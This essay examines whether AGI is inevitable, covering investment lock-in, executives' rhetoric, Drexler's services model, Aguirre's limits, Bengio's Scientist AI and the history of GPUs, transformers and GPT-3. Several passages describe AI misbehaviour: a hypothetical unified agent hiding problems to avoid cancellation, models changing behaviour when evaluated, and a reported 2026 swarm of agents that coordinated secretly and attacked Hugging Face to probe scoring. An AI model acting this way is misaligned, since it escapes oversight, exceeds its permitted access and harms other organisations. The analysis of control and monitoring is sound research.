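AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits are so large and vague that people can use them to justify almost any sacrifice today. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres, despite the energy they use, and let AI solve it. AI Now points out that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the technology would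 solve the problem. Andreessen uses the same kind of reasoning against regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his 2023 claim that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths a missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Both men may be right about the benefits, but weighing a possible benefit against a certain sacrifice requires a probability and some account of how the benefit would come about.

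The journalist Karen Hao, in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires, which took other people's land and labour and justified it as a civilising mission. In her account, the belief in AGI gives the companies a similar justification, and the industry's present form resulted from particular people's choices.

Such a belief can also help bring about what it predicts. Sociologists who study expectations have described how this works for many technologies. Somebody forecasts that a technology is close. Investors who believe the forecast fund a laboratory to work on it, and ambitious researchers join because the most exciting work seems to be there. With more money and better staff, the laboratory produces something impressive. People then take the result as confirmation of the forecast, although it might not have happened without the money, and the next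 round of funding is larger.

OpenAI went through each of these steps. Its founders believed that AGI was coming, donors and then Microsoft funded it, and some staff joined because of the mission. The result was GPT-3, which convinced rivals that scaling worked. Once a lot of money has gone in, it becomes hard to stop. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of four countries' AI policies in which Bareis and Katzenbach call this a "lock-in", because investments need returns and governments have promises to keep. O'Sullivan adds that other research suffers. Someone who might have worked on explainable AI takes a job scaling up language models instead, so there are fewer alternatives later.

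An accurate forecast of AGI doesn't prove that AGI was inevitable, because the forecast can affect whether investors fund it. Suppose AGI would return ten times investors' money, so they will fund it only if they think its chance of success within ten years is above 10%. The true chance is 20% with their money and 2% without it. If a respected forecaster says 20%, investors fund it and her forecast is correct. If she says 2%, they don't, and that forecast is correct too. Either way, she could look back and conclude that she had simply predicted what was going to happen, even though the chance of success depended on what investors believed.

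Belief can bring a feasible technology forward, perhaps by many years, but it can't make an unworkable machine work in the way that a rumour of a bank's failure can make the bank fail. If the true chance in the example were 2% with or without the money, the investors would almost certainly lose their money. Governments can also waste money on technology that isn't ready. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, hoping for new military capabilities and worried about Japan, spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative to advance AI in general. AI Now Institute describes it as a failure even by its own aims. The initiative also shows that a government can pursue broad AI without any help from effective altruists.

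It is hard to tell these two situations apart while investment continues, because people may count almost any progress as confirmation. O'Sullivan complains that the press treats every improvement in a language model as a step towards AGI. He also says that people have kept promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He is right that many early forecasts failed. But AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and we can't tell from those failures whether the latest forecast is premature too.

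### How people write about inevitability

If forecasts attract money, the way executives write about AGI has practical effects. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. The method is critical discourse analysis, which looks at how a text's wording, framing and omissions support somebody's authority. Barkett finds that both authors do four things:

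- They distance themselves from prophets and then prophesy. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who act like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to imagine doubled lifespans and the end of most cancer.
- They present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age to the Industrial Age, and then to the Intelligence Age.
- They admit a risk and quickly move past it. Altman grants that the story won't be entirely positive, but says the upside is "so tremendous" that people must find a way through.
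- They make their companies seem indispensable without mentioning revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett thinks rival companies would normally want to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from their shared position as frontier developers, who need the public to accept their authority over a technology that hardly anyone else understands. This is plausible, but two essays can't establish it. Barkett accepts that imitation and common market pressures may explain some of the similarity, and that a study of texts can't show whether readers believed them. A frontier developer whose leader writes differently would be a useful comparison, but Barkett says no other company is in quite the same position, which leaves no comparison that could refute the claim.

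Some of the evidence for inevitability is also weaker than Barkett suggests. Altman wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold that will. Amodei comes closest to calling anything inevitable in a passage about democracy and the rule of law, and even there he hedges with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Both men plainly expect and want very powerful AI, but neither claims in these passages that it will come whatever anyone does.

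*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), another study of AI executives, treats technological determinism as the foundation of their outlook. In its account, the executives add to this the belief that technological change is always progress and always the best way to solve a problem. Separating the two beliefs is useful because someone can think a technology is inevitable and still dread it.

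Oldenburg and Papyshev include the critics in their comparison. They took one manifesto from each of three camps: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears extinction; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. For each, they asked what future the camp hopes for, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much people can still change.

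They found determinism in all three camps. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance if markets are free, and DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality. Each camp also thinks that only its own remedy can change the outcome. For MIRI this is a worldwide "off switch", for Andreessen it is freedom from regulation, and for DAIR it is power for the communities that AI affects.

This is a fair warning to critics who think only the other side tells deterministic stories. But Oldenburg and Papyshev use "deterministic" very broadly. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. MIRI and DAIR make the same kind of conditional claim, and both ask people to act on it. DAIR even defends the right not to build a harmful system, which nobody would bother to do if they thought the system was inevitable. The study does show that each camp considers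 few ways of changing course, though one text per camp is weak evidence even for that. Oldenburg and Papyshev also leave open how these ideas reach policymakers.

### Believers who want to stop it

MIRI's call for a halt complicates Gebru and Torres's idea of a single "TESCREAL" bundle, which includes Yudkowsky, DeepMind, OpenAI and Andreessen. Yudkowsky's writing helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, but his institute, MIRI, now wants governments to stop their work. Andreessen wants the work to continue and treats people like Yudkowsky as enemies of progress.

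The label's defenders can say that it was never meant to describe a single group with one programme. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes it as covering "distinct but overlapping communities". According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres has compared effective altruists with effective accelerationists and found their visions of the future "more or less identical". Both imagine advanced AI, the spread of intelligence through space and an almost unlimited future, but they disagree about how to get there safely. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's paper, contends that the threat of apocalypse hasn't stopped members of the bundle from developing AGI, but instead spurs them to develop it first.

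That is a good description of OpenAI's founding. Altman thought AI was coming, feared what Google might do with it, and concluded that someone else should get there first. It also describes much of the early funding, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money to make AGI safer. But it doesn't describe MIRI today, or anyone else who responds to the same fear by campaigning for a ban. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* notes the same ambiguity in longtermism, where concern for the far future can lead someone to criticise AGI as a threat to humanity's survival or to pursue it as necessary for humanity's long-term future.

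People in these communities are more likely to care a great deal about superintelligence, but their membership doesn't indicate whether they will fund it or fight it. That difference matters most to whether anyone will build it. It also makes the effect of weakening these communities uncertain. Without them, the laboratories might have started later, but the campaign to stop superintelligence would also have lost many of its earliest and most committed members.

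## The view that general AI need not take the form of one autonomous agent

Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-defined systems instead of general ones. Some other critics of the race to superintelligence think AI can become general, and even far more capable than people, without anyone putting all that ability into a single system with its own goals. If they are right, people can still choose whether to build such a system, even if very capable AI is inevitable.

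### General ability without a single mind

Eric Drexler worked out the fullest version of this view between 2016 and 2018, in documents he shared with people working on AI safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the systems AI developers were actually producing, whereas many of his earlier readers pictured superintelligence as a mind pursuing goals. Most of these systems translated text, recognised images or searched the web, and he calls them services. He defines general intelligence as the ability to develop and deliver new services as people ask for them. If a hospital asks for a system to read a new kind of scan and gets one the next day, it has used general intelligence, even if the new system can do nothing else.

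On this definition, the system that learns doesn't have to be the system that acts. A company can pool data from the millions of miles its self-driving cars travel each day, train an improved driving system centrally, and send a fixed copy to every car. No car needs the ability to redesign itself, and the company can test the new version before anyone rides in a car that uses it.

An AI system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. An excellent translation system, for example, would have extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop. Drexler adds that making it better and cheaper to run would focus it even more on translation, because computation spent on anything else is wasted.

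People who expect a unified agent often rely on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Drexler thinks the explosion could happen without a self-improving machine. If advances in AI gradually let people automate every human task, they will also be able to automate the tasks that make up AI research. One system might propose network designs while others run the experiments and check the results. By 2019 researchers were already using software to search for better network designs and training algorithms, though people had to define the search space. As researchers automate more of the work, progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. Drexler expects self-rewriting agents to be harder to build, and so to arrive after this process is well under way. AI agents would be one product among others, which customers could order for particular jobs.

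Drexler agrees with many believers in inevitability that AI will probably become very capable and general, but he disagrees with them about its form. He shows that fast progress doesn't require a unified agent, but he assumes that AI can automate every task and that research can be divided almost entirely into tasks. Someone still has to decide, for instance, which line of research to abandon. If people hand that decision to AI too, the research system starts to resemble the unified agent he considers unnecessary.

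### Two ways to build a bridge

Suppose a county has to replace an old road bridge. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's retrospective from around January 2026, describes how AI services could handle a project like this by dividing the work into planning, choosing, carrying out and monitoring, much as large organisations already do.

Several design systems propose competing designs, including a steel arch and a row of concrete girders. Other systems look for faults, such as a pier that a flood could undermine. The council's engineers question the designs, and the council picks the girders and approves €40 million. A purchasing agent may then spend up to €6 million on materials from approved suppliers. An inspection system compares sensor readings with the design. When it reports soft clay under the east pier, the design systems suggest deeper foundations or a longer span, and the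 council decides which to pay for.

Suppose the county gives the whole job to a unified agent, whose goal is a safe crossing at the lowest cost over 50 years. The agent designs the bridge, negotiates with suppliers and hires contractors. When it finds the clay, it moves the crossing 300 metres upstream, buys the land and redraws the road. A year later, it begins lobbying the regional government to keep heavy lorries off the bridge, which serves the goal although nobody asked for it.

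| | AI services | Unified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The council holds the overall aim, and each system has one job with a budget and an end | The agent holds the overall aim and sets itself smaller ones |
| Memory | The county owns the project files and shows each system what its job requires | The agent keeps its own record, from the first sketch to the last repair |
| Authority | The council chooses the design and releases the money | The agent chooses, spends and signs |

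The AI could be equally intelligent in both cases. The difference matters most if the council cancels the bridge. The purchasing agent's job is over, and none of the other systems has a goal that the cancellation would defeat. But the cancellation would defeat the unified agent's goal, so that agent has a reason to hide any problem that might lead the council to cancel. This is why *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats bounded tasks as much safer than open-ended goals. A system that has to finish a job on time and within budget gains little by acquiring extra resources or preserving itself.

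However, services keep the council in charge only if councillors have the time and knowledge to reject proposals. If the design systems produce 40 proposals a day, the council may approve whichever one another system ranks first. The council would keep its formal authority, but the ranking would in effect determine which bridge was built. Drexler expects AI advisers to help by pointing out problems and trade-offs, but this would only help councillors who use the advice to question proposals rather than always following it.

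### What Drexler has revised

In 2023, after GPT-4 came out, Drexler revisited his report. He had expected many specialised systems, but a single general model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this still fitted his account, since developers could adapt the model to each job, and its general abilities made that easier. But it weakened one of his arguments against unified agents, that a single system able to do everything would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build some.

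Drexler also conceded that in a world of AI services, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. The 2019 report had already warned that services could help people develop such agents. Someone could order an agent with an open-ended goal, just as a county could order a bridge design. Drexler hopes AI security services could contain such agents, but defenders would need to have those services running before the agents appeared.

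Drexler's 2026 retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is more confident. It claims that systems with many components have become dominant, and that so-called agentic products organise work on tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. In support, it cites a February 2024 remark by Berkeley researchers that the best results increasingly come from compound systems. That is some evidence about how developers build AI, but it doesn't settle whether Drexler was right about agents, because a system with many components can still pursue one goal, as an army does under one commander. To tell whether such a system is a collection of services, we would need to know who sets its goals and who can overrule it.

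### Aguirre's proposal to keep three properties apart

Drexler explains how people could organise AI, while Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop people from building the most dangerous kind. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, he classifies systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre would prohibit systems with high levels of all three.

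He would still let people combine AI components with ordinary software, as in the county's bridge project. No component would come close to AGI. Only the combined system would be both general and highly capable, and people would control it. This exception makes the rule harder to enforce. If someone replaced the council's approval with an automatic "yes", the same components would together have all three properties. Inspectors would have to examine how the parts are connected and who approves what, as well as how powerful each part is.

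Aguirre also wants to limit the computation developers use, to keep AI's general capability at roughly human level. He expects companies to respond by making smaller models better and more specialised. The limit would have to come down as algorithms improved. It would restrict intelligence more than autonomy, because a programmer can make an existing model much more autonomous without a new training run, using ordinary software that turns each result into the next instruction.

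For systems with some autonomy, *Engineering the future* calls for a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The county might require that the purchasing agent have less than a one-in-a-million chance of overspending each year, and prove that the payment software rejects any order over the limit. Aguirre says people can already write such proofs for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will help them prove more. That seems realistic for a spending limit, but proving that an agent will never mislead a supplier is much harder.

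He admits that doing without AGI has a serious drawback, because it would delay cures for some diseases. But he argues that humanity can build AGI later if it finds a safe way, and might not recover from building it too soon. Patients who die in the meantime would not benefit, though avoiding a small risk of extinction could justify a long delay. He is also cautious about his own alternative, and answers "a clear…maybe" when asked whether society can manage powerful AI tools.

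### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, worries that organising AI well won't be enough if the models acquire goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that current training could produce goals nobody specified. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. Drexler is less worried, because evolution selected animals for survival while developers select models for how well they perform tasks. But he accepts that models can learn goal-directed behaviour from text. If Bengio is right about how readily models acquire goals, the system that the council uses only to check the county's bridge design might have aims of its own.

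Bengio's team proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts what agents will do without being an agent itself. It would work in four steps:

1. Software separates facts from claims in the training data. Suppose ten newspapers write that a bridge is safe. The software records as fact that they wrote it, and leaves the bridge's safety as an unknown.
2. A model called the Predictor estimates the probability of the unknowns. A second model, the Explainer, suggests what might account for the evidence. Perhaps all ten newspapers copied one press release, in which case they are hardly better evidence than a single article.
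3. Developers train the Predictor on fixed data. They never reward it for what happens after somebody acts on its answers, so it has no incentive to steer people towards a particular outcome.
4. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100 if it publishes a calculation. Publishing would raise the odds about tenfold, so the code would withhold the calculation if its limit were lower than that.

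The third step is meant to prevent hidden goals. If developers rewarded a model whenever engineers approved a bridge, it could learn to reassure the engineers. The Predictor can still forecast that a warning will cause a panic, but its training never rewards it for causing or preventing one.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

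R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training data about equally well, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together, which random errors rarely do. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. The inequality is only as reassuring as these two arguments, since Bengio and colleagues don't offer measured values for R or C.

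They also acknowledge that they haven't completed an algorithm for the first step and that the proof covers a single Predictor, not several that interact. Somebody could also turn an honest Predictor into part of an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. So Scientist AI, like Drexler's services, gives people an alternative to unified agents but doesn't prevent anyone from building one.

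Scientist AI was still under development in late 2026. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to CAD 300 million (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini.

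Bengio has said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That will be difficult with about US$216 million from Canada and Germany, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres. If the guardrail works, it may also make companies more willing to deploy autonomous agents, which they already sell.

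### Dropping AGI as the field's goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors want researchers to reconsider what they are aiming for before they argue about how to build it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, four of which concern the form AI takes.

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use one word for different goals, as they do with "AGI." A related trap, "presuming value-neutrality," is treating the choice between those goals as purely technical. People can reasonably object, for example, to the autonomy in OpenAI's definition of AGI or to its emphasis on economic value.

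"Generality debt" means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. The county would have a lot of generality debt with its unified agent, because nobody had decided whether a bridge builder may buy land or lobby a government.

In the "goal lottery", luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals that it can't justify on their merits. The paper's examples include deep learning, which researchers neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems. Its revival in the 2010s owed a lot to the availability of chips that could do many calculations at once. This is good evidence that a field's priorities at any moment may be accidental, but weaker evidence that the outcome is accidental. Deep learning did succeed once the hardware suited it, as a technological determinist would expect.

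*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* also considers the reply that researchers should keep the goal and define it better. The paper concedes that this might work. But people often like AGI as a goal because it promises to unify the field, and the paper favors many specific goals instead. If researchers took the paper's advice, fewer would set out to build a unified agent, though they might still use general models as a convenient starting point for specific products.

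### One model behind many agents

Developers now commonly use one general model as the basis for many AI agents. One copy may write software while another answers customer complaints, each with its own instructions and permissions. The model is far broader than the separate systems Drexler imagined in 2019, but sharing it doesn't make these agents a single agent. Their goals, their memory between jobs and their permissions depend largely on the software and instructions around the model.

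Sharing a model makes it harder for AI systems to check one another. Suppose a design system makes a serious error in the bridge, and each of two checking systems misses 5% of such errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the error only 0.25% of the time. If they are copies of one model and miss exactly the same errors, both will miss it 5% of the time, or twenty times as often. In 2023, Drexler proposed addressing this by making the copies differ through training and instructions, and by keeping critics from remembering earlier exchanges. The county could also buy its second checker from another developer, though models trained on much the same text may still share some errors.

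### Telling a unified agent from a collection of services

Many agents may work together under an orchestrator, a program that divides up the work. To find out whether they form a unified agent, an inspector could check who controls the goals, memory and authority:

| What to check | A test | Result for services | Result for a unified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goals | Cancel the bridge | Orders for steel stop | The system looks for another way to get it built |
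| Shared memory | Delete the common files | People can do so, and the next job starts afresh | The system has copies elsewhere and carries on |
| Power to start tasks | Trace each task back to its origin | Each comes from a person's request | Many come from the system itself |
| Who can stop it | Switch off one part, then all of it | Each part stays off | Other parts restart it or take over its work |

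No single test result shows that a system is a unified agent, since office workers routinely share project files and a thermostat starts tasks without being asked. The system is close to a unified agent if it passes its goals from job to job, chooses new tasks to serve them, and keeps going when people try to stop it. It also matters how long this behaviour lasts and how many domains it covers. Controlled tests can mislead too. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

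In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) recounts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

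By these criteria, the swarm wasn't a collection of services, because the agents had built themselves a shared memory and begun an attack that nobody had assigned. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents in the year's incidents as coordinating "toward goals nobody had specified". But the swarm doesn't meet the definition of a unified agent either, and was closer to a temporary conspiracy. Some 500 agents didn't join in, and the apparent aim concerned one evaluation, not many domains over a long period.

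This counts against Drexler's confidence in bounded tasks. The agents had a limited assignment, yet hundreds of them broke into another organisation's systems in connection with it. Drexler could fairly reply that his architecture also requires firm limits on what each system can access, and that those limits failed here. But then the safety of AI services depends on containing systems that may be very good at breaking into computers.

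It also depends on someone noticing in time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents throughout, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found only on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

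## Whether AI would have reached this point without the people who sought it

The models that developers now turn into agents came from a short series of steps. Researchers got neural networks working on graphics chips around 2010, Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI followed with GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. People who wanted AGI took several of these steps. To know how much those people mattered, we need to estimate what would have happened without a given person, group or decision.

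Nobody can rerun history, but some evidence bears on the question. If other people were already working on the same thing before they heard of the first result, the first group was probably replaceable. Without that group, the result would usually have been delayed by at least as long as others took to match it, because they had the result to guide them. If someone took a step even though the expected returns didn't justify it, market incentives might not have produced that step at that time.

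### Chips made for games

Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning long before the ideas worked. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But most of the field did not consider deep networks promising until about three decades after the main components arrived. A deep network needs a huge number of simple multiplications at once, and the processors of the time handled instructions one after another.

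Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks kept losing this lottery. Several groups built special computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited logic programs better than neural networks. Without a consumer market, nobody could afford to keep improving the few that did suit neural networks.

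Gamers eventually paid for the development of a chip that suited neural networks. The graphics processing unit (GPU) draws images by doing many simple calculations in parallel, and neural networks require the same kind of computation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

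Separate teams published neural networks running on GPUs in 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2010. A Swiss group won image-recognition contests with such networks in 2011, a year before AlexNet, the Toronto network that usually gets the credit. So the move to GPUs didn't depend on any one team, and it owed little to the communities that founded DeepMind and OpenAI.

Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" calls the GPU's role a "hardware fluke". AI researchers were lucky that a chip they hadn't ordered suited their work, but game makers would have wanted fast graphics anyway. The paper is better evidence that AI could have taken a different form. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were designed to fix known weaknesses in image recognition. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so few people will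 make one for an unproven idea.

### The transformer, and a scaling law nobody bet on

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, mainly as a better way to translate. It compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, using the matrix multiplications that GPUs do fastest. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the design's suitability for GPUs attracted money and tools, which made it even more dominant, and that its success could then look theoretically inevitable even though it was partly due to convenience.

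Other researchers were close to inventing the transformer. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal had introduced attention, the mechanism at its core, in 2014. A month before the transformer appeared, Facebook published a translation network that also processed words in parallel. Somebody would probably have found a design about as good within a year or two. We can't measure how long rivals would have taken to match the transformer on their own, because Google published the design.

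The discovery that scale improves performance also came from more than one group. OpenAI published its scaling paper in January 2020, but *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, had reported much the same regularity two years earlier. The Baidu researchers trained models on increasingly large portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time, and found the best model size for each. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, using about 50 years' worth of GPU time.

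In all four fields the error fell along a power law:

error ∝ (amount of training data)^β

For translation, β was about −0.128, so ten times the data cut the error by about a quarter. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that people should keep scaling up computation. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which appeared four months before OpenAI's paper, cites several other studies that had found power laws in the amount of data.

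The scaling curve looks like a case of multiple discovery, though the discoveries weren't fully independent. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 Baidu paper on speech recognition whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later guided OpenAI's scaling research. More importantly, Baidu had the curve in 2017 and didn't train anything like GPT-3. Anyone who read the literature could have learned of the curve, but OpenAI was the first to stake a large part of its budget on it.

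### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Within about six months, two young researchers from Brown University had made a copy, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

GPT-3 took longer to match. The fullest account is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but kept it private for another year. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3 was published.

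Naver, the South Korean search company, had a large language model a year after GPT-3. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes it as a Korean variant of GPT-3, with 82 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens of training text. In China, Huawei and its partners announced a model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, but they had trained it on far too little text for its size. Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu released one in August 2022 that was probably better than GPT-3. The necessary skill therefore existed well outside Silicon Valley, but all these teams published after GPT-3, and Naver was openly following it.

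Money explains some of the delay. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. Google could easily afford that, but a university couldn't. The case studies support Branwen's view that Google and DeepMind had the means to match GPT-3 but weren't yet convinced that scaling would be worthwhile.

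Rethink Priorities concludes that multiple discovery played no significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. It estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, somebody else would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, but it is carefully reasoned.

However, it estimates the effect of removing two papers, a much smaller change than removing the people who sought AGI. DeepMind was the quickest to match GPT-3, and its founders wanted AGI too. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were scaling up language models in 2019 and early 2020, but by then they had all seen GPT-2. Without OpenAI or DeepMind, the next developer would have started later and had less earlier work to build on.

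### ChatGPT and reasoning models

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several rivals had something similar. Google had described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but hadn't released either to the general public. Two of the engineers behind them left in frustration and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but hadn't released it. In March 2023 Google, Anthropic and Baidu all released chatbots, at least to some users.

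OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT therefore mainly affected the timing. If OpenAI had waited, Character.AI or somebody else might have had the same effect some months later, or the public might have got to know language models gradually, through search engines and office software.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and hid most of the model's working from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well, and explained how it had trained the model. Other companies had been working independently on reasoning before o1. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better on hard problems if they write out the steps, and in February 2024 DeepSeek had published a mathematics model trained with the same reinforcement-learning method that it later used for R1. DeepSeek might well have built a reasoning model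 without OpenAI's example, perhaps a year later. But DeepSeek also wants to build AGI, so its success is little evidence of what companies without that goal would have done.

| Step | Who else was close beforehand | How long others took to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks on GPUs, 2012 | Several teams, from 2004 onwards | No time: a Swiss group was already winning contests |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Facebook, with a different parallel design | Unknown, because Google published the method |
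| GPT-2, February 2019 | Google, with smaller models | About 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Nobody known to be working at that scale | 7 months in private (DeepMind), 12 in Korea, 23 for a deliberate replica |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google, Anthropic and Character.AI | 4 months or less |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek, in mathematics | About 4 months |

Believers seem to have mattered most for the GPT-3 step. It has the longest lags, and no one else is known to have been attempting it.

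### Why fast copying proves little

DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, but it already knew that the method worked and that customers and investors were impressed by it. Without that knowledge, it might have taken much longer or never tried. Such lags are therefore weak evidence for the common argument that the technology was inevitable and that it hardly mattered that OpenAI did it first.

A demonstration also gives rivals practical help, because it often comes with a paper and they can train their own models on the new model's answers. Even refusing to share a model can encourage copying. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its own servers instead of releasing the model. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, treat the models that others have since released openly, including Meta's Llama series, as effectively a response to that decision, and they think these models have probably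 sped up research overall. If they are right, OpenAI's choice led to some of the competitors that people now cite as proof that the choice didn't matter.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the best closed ones by a few months. This is good evidence that a frontier developer can't keep a capability to itself for long, which should worry a government that wants to contain a dangerous one. But it isn't evidence of how soon the followers would have produced the capability with nobody to follow. If the leaders stopped, the followers would catch up within months and then have to find the next step themselves.

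### Nvidia's revenue and Drago's list

Barnett and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on copying. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at GPT-4's level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. Barnett and colleagues' theory predicts this short gap between an invention and its prerequisites.

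The estimate of two years may well be right, but it describes a history in which OpenAI existed and believers had already trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 and persuaded Microsoft to pay for more. To find out whether the believers were necessary, we would need to know how long the gap would have been without them, and we can't learn that from Nvidia's accounts. If OpenAI had never existed and Google had trained an equivalent model in 2027, Barnett and colleagues could still have said that the invention came soon after its prerequisites.

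Nvidia's sales also depended partly on the people whose influence is in question. Companies that expected a lot from deep learning bought its chips, and Nvidia used the proceeds to design better ones. People who believed in AGI could have made GPT-4 arrive sooner, but only as early as the hardware allowed. Nobody could have trained it in 2012.

Drago replies by citing three decisions that he says weren't driven by profit: Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. He concludes that, as a result, "we are decades closer to general intelligence."

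These decisions aren't equally good evidence. Google may have lost a great deal by publishing the transformer, but nobody knew that in 2017, and publication was normal. *Publication decisions for large language models* finds that several years later, researchers at the leading laboratories still had a strong incentive to publish details of their methods. A company that forbids publication may lose the people who make its discoveries. The staff who released ChatGPT expected little from a cheap experiment, so they weren't sacrificing profit by trying it.

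The funding of OpenAI is the strongest of the three. Brian Merchant quotes Altman telling an audience, before ChatGPT, "We have never made any revenue, we have no current plans to make revenue." Altman planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to repay the investors. A conventional company would have struggled to raise money on those terms. Without donors who cared about AGI, OpenAI probably wouldn't have existed in time to bet on GPT-3.

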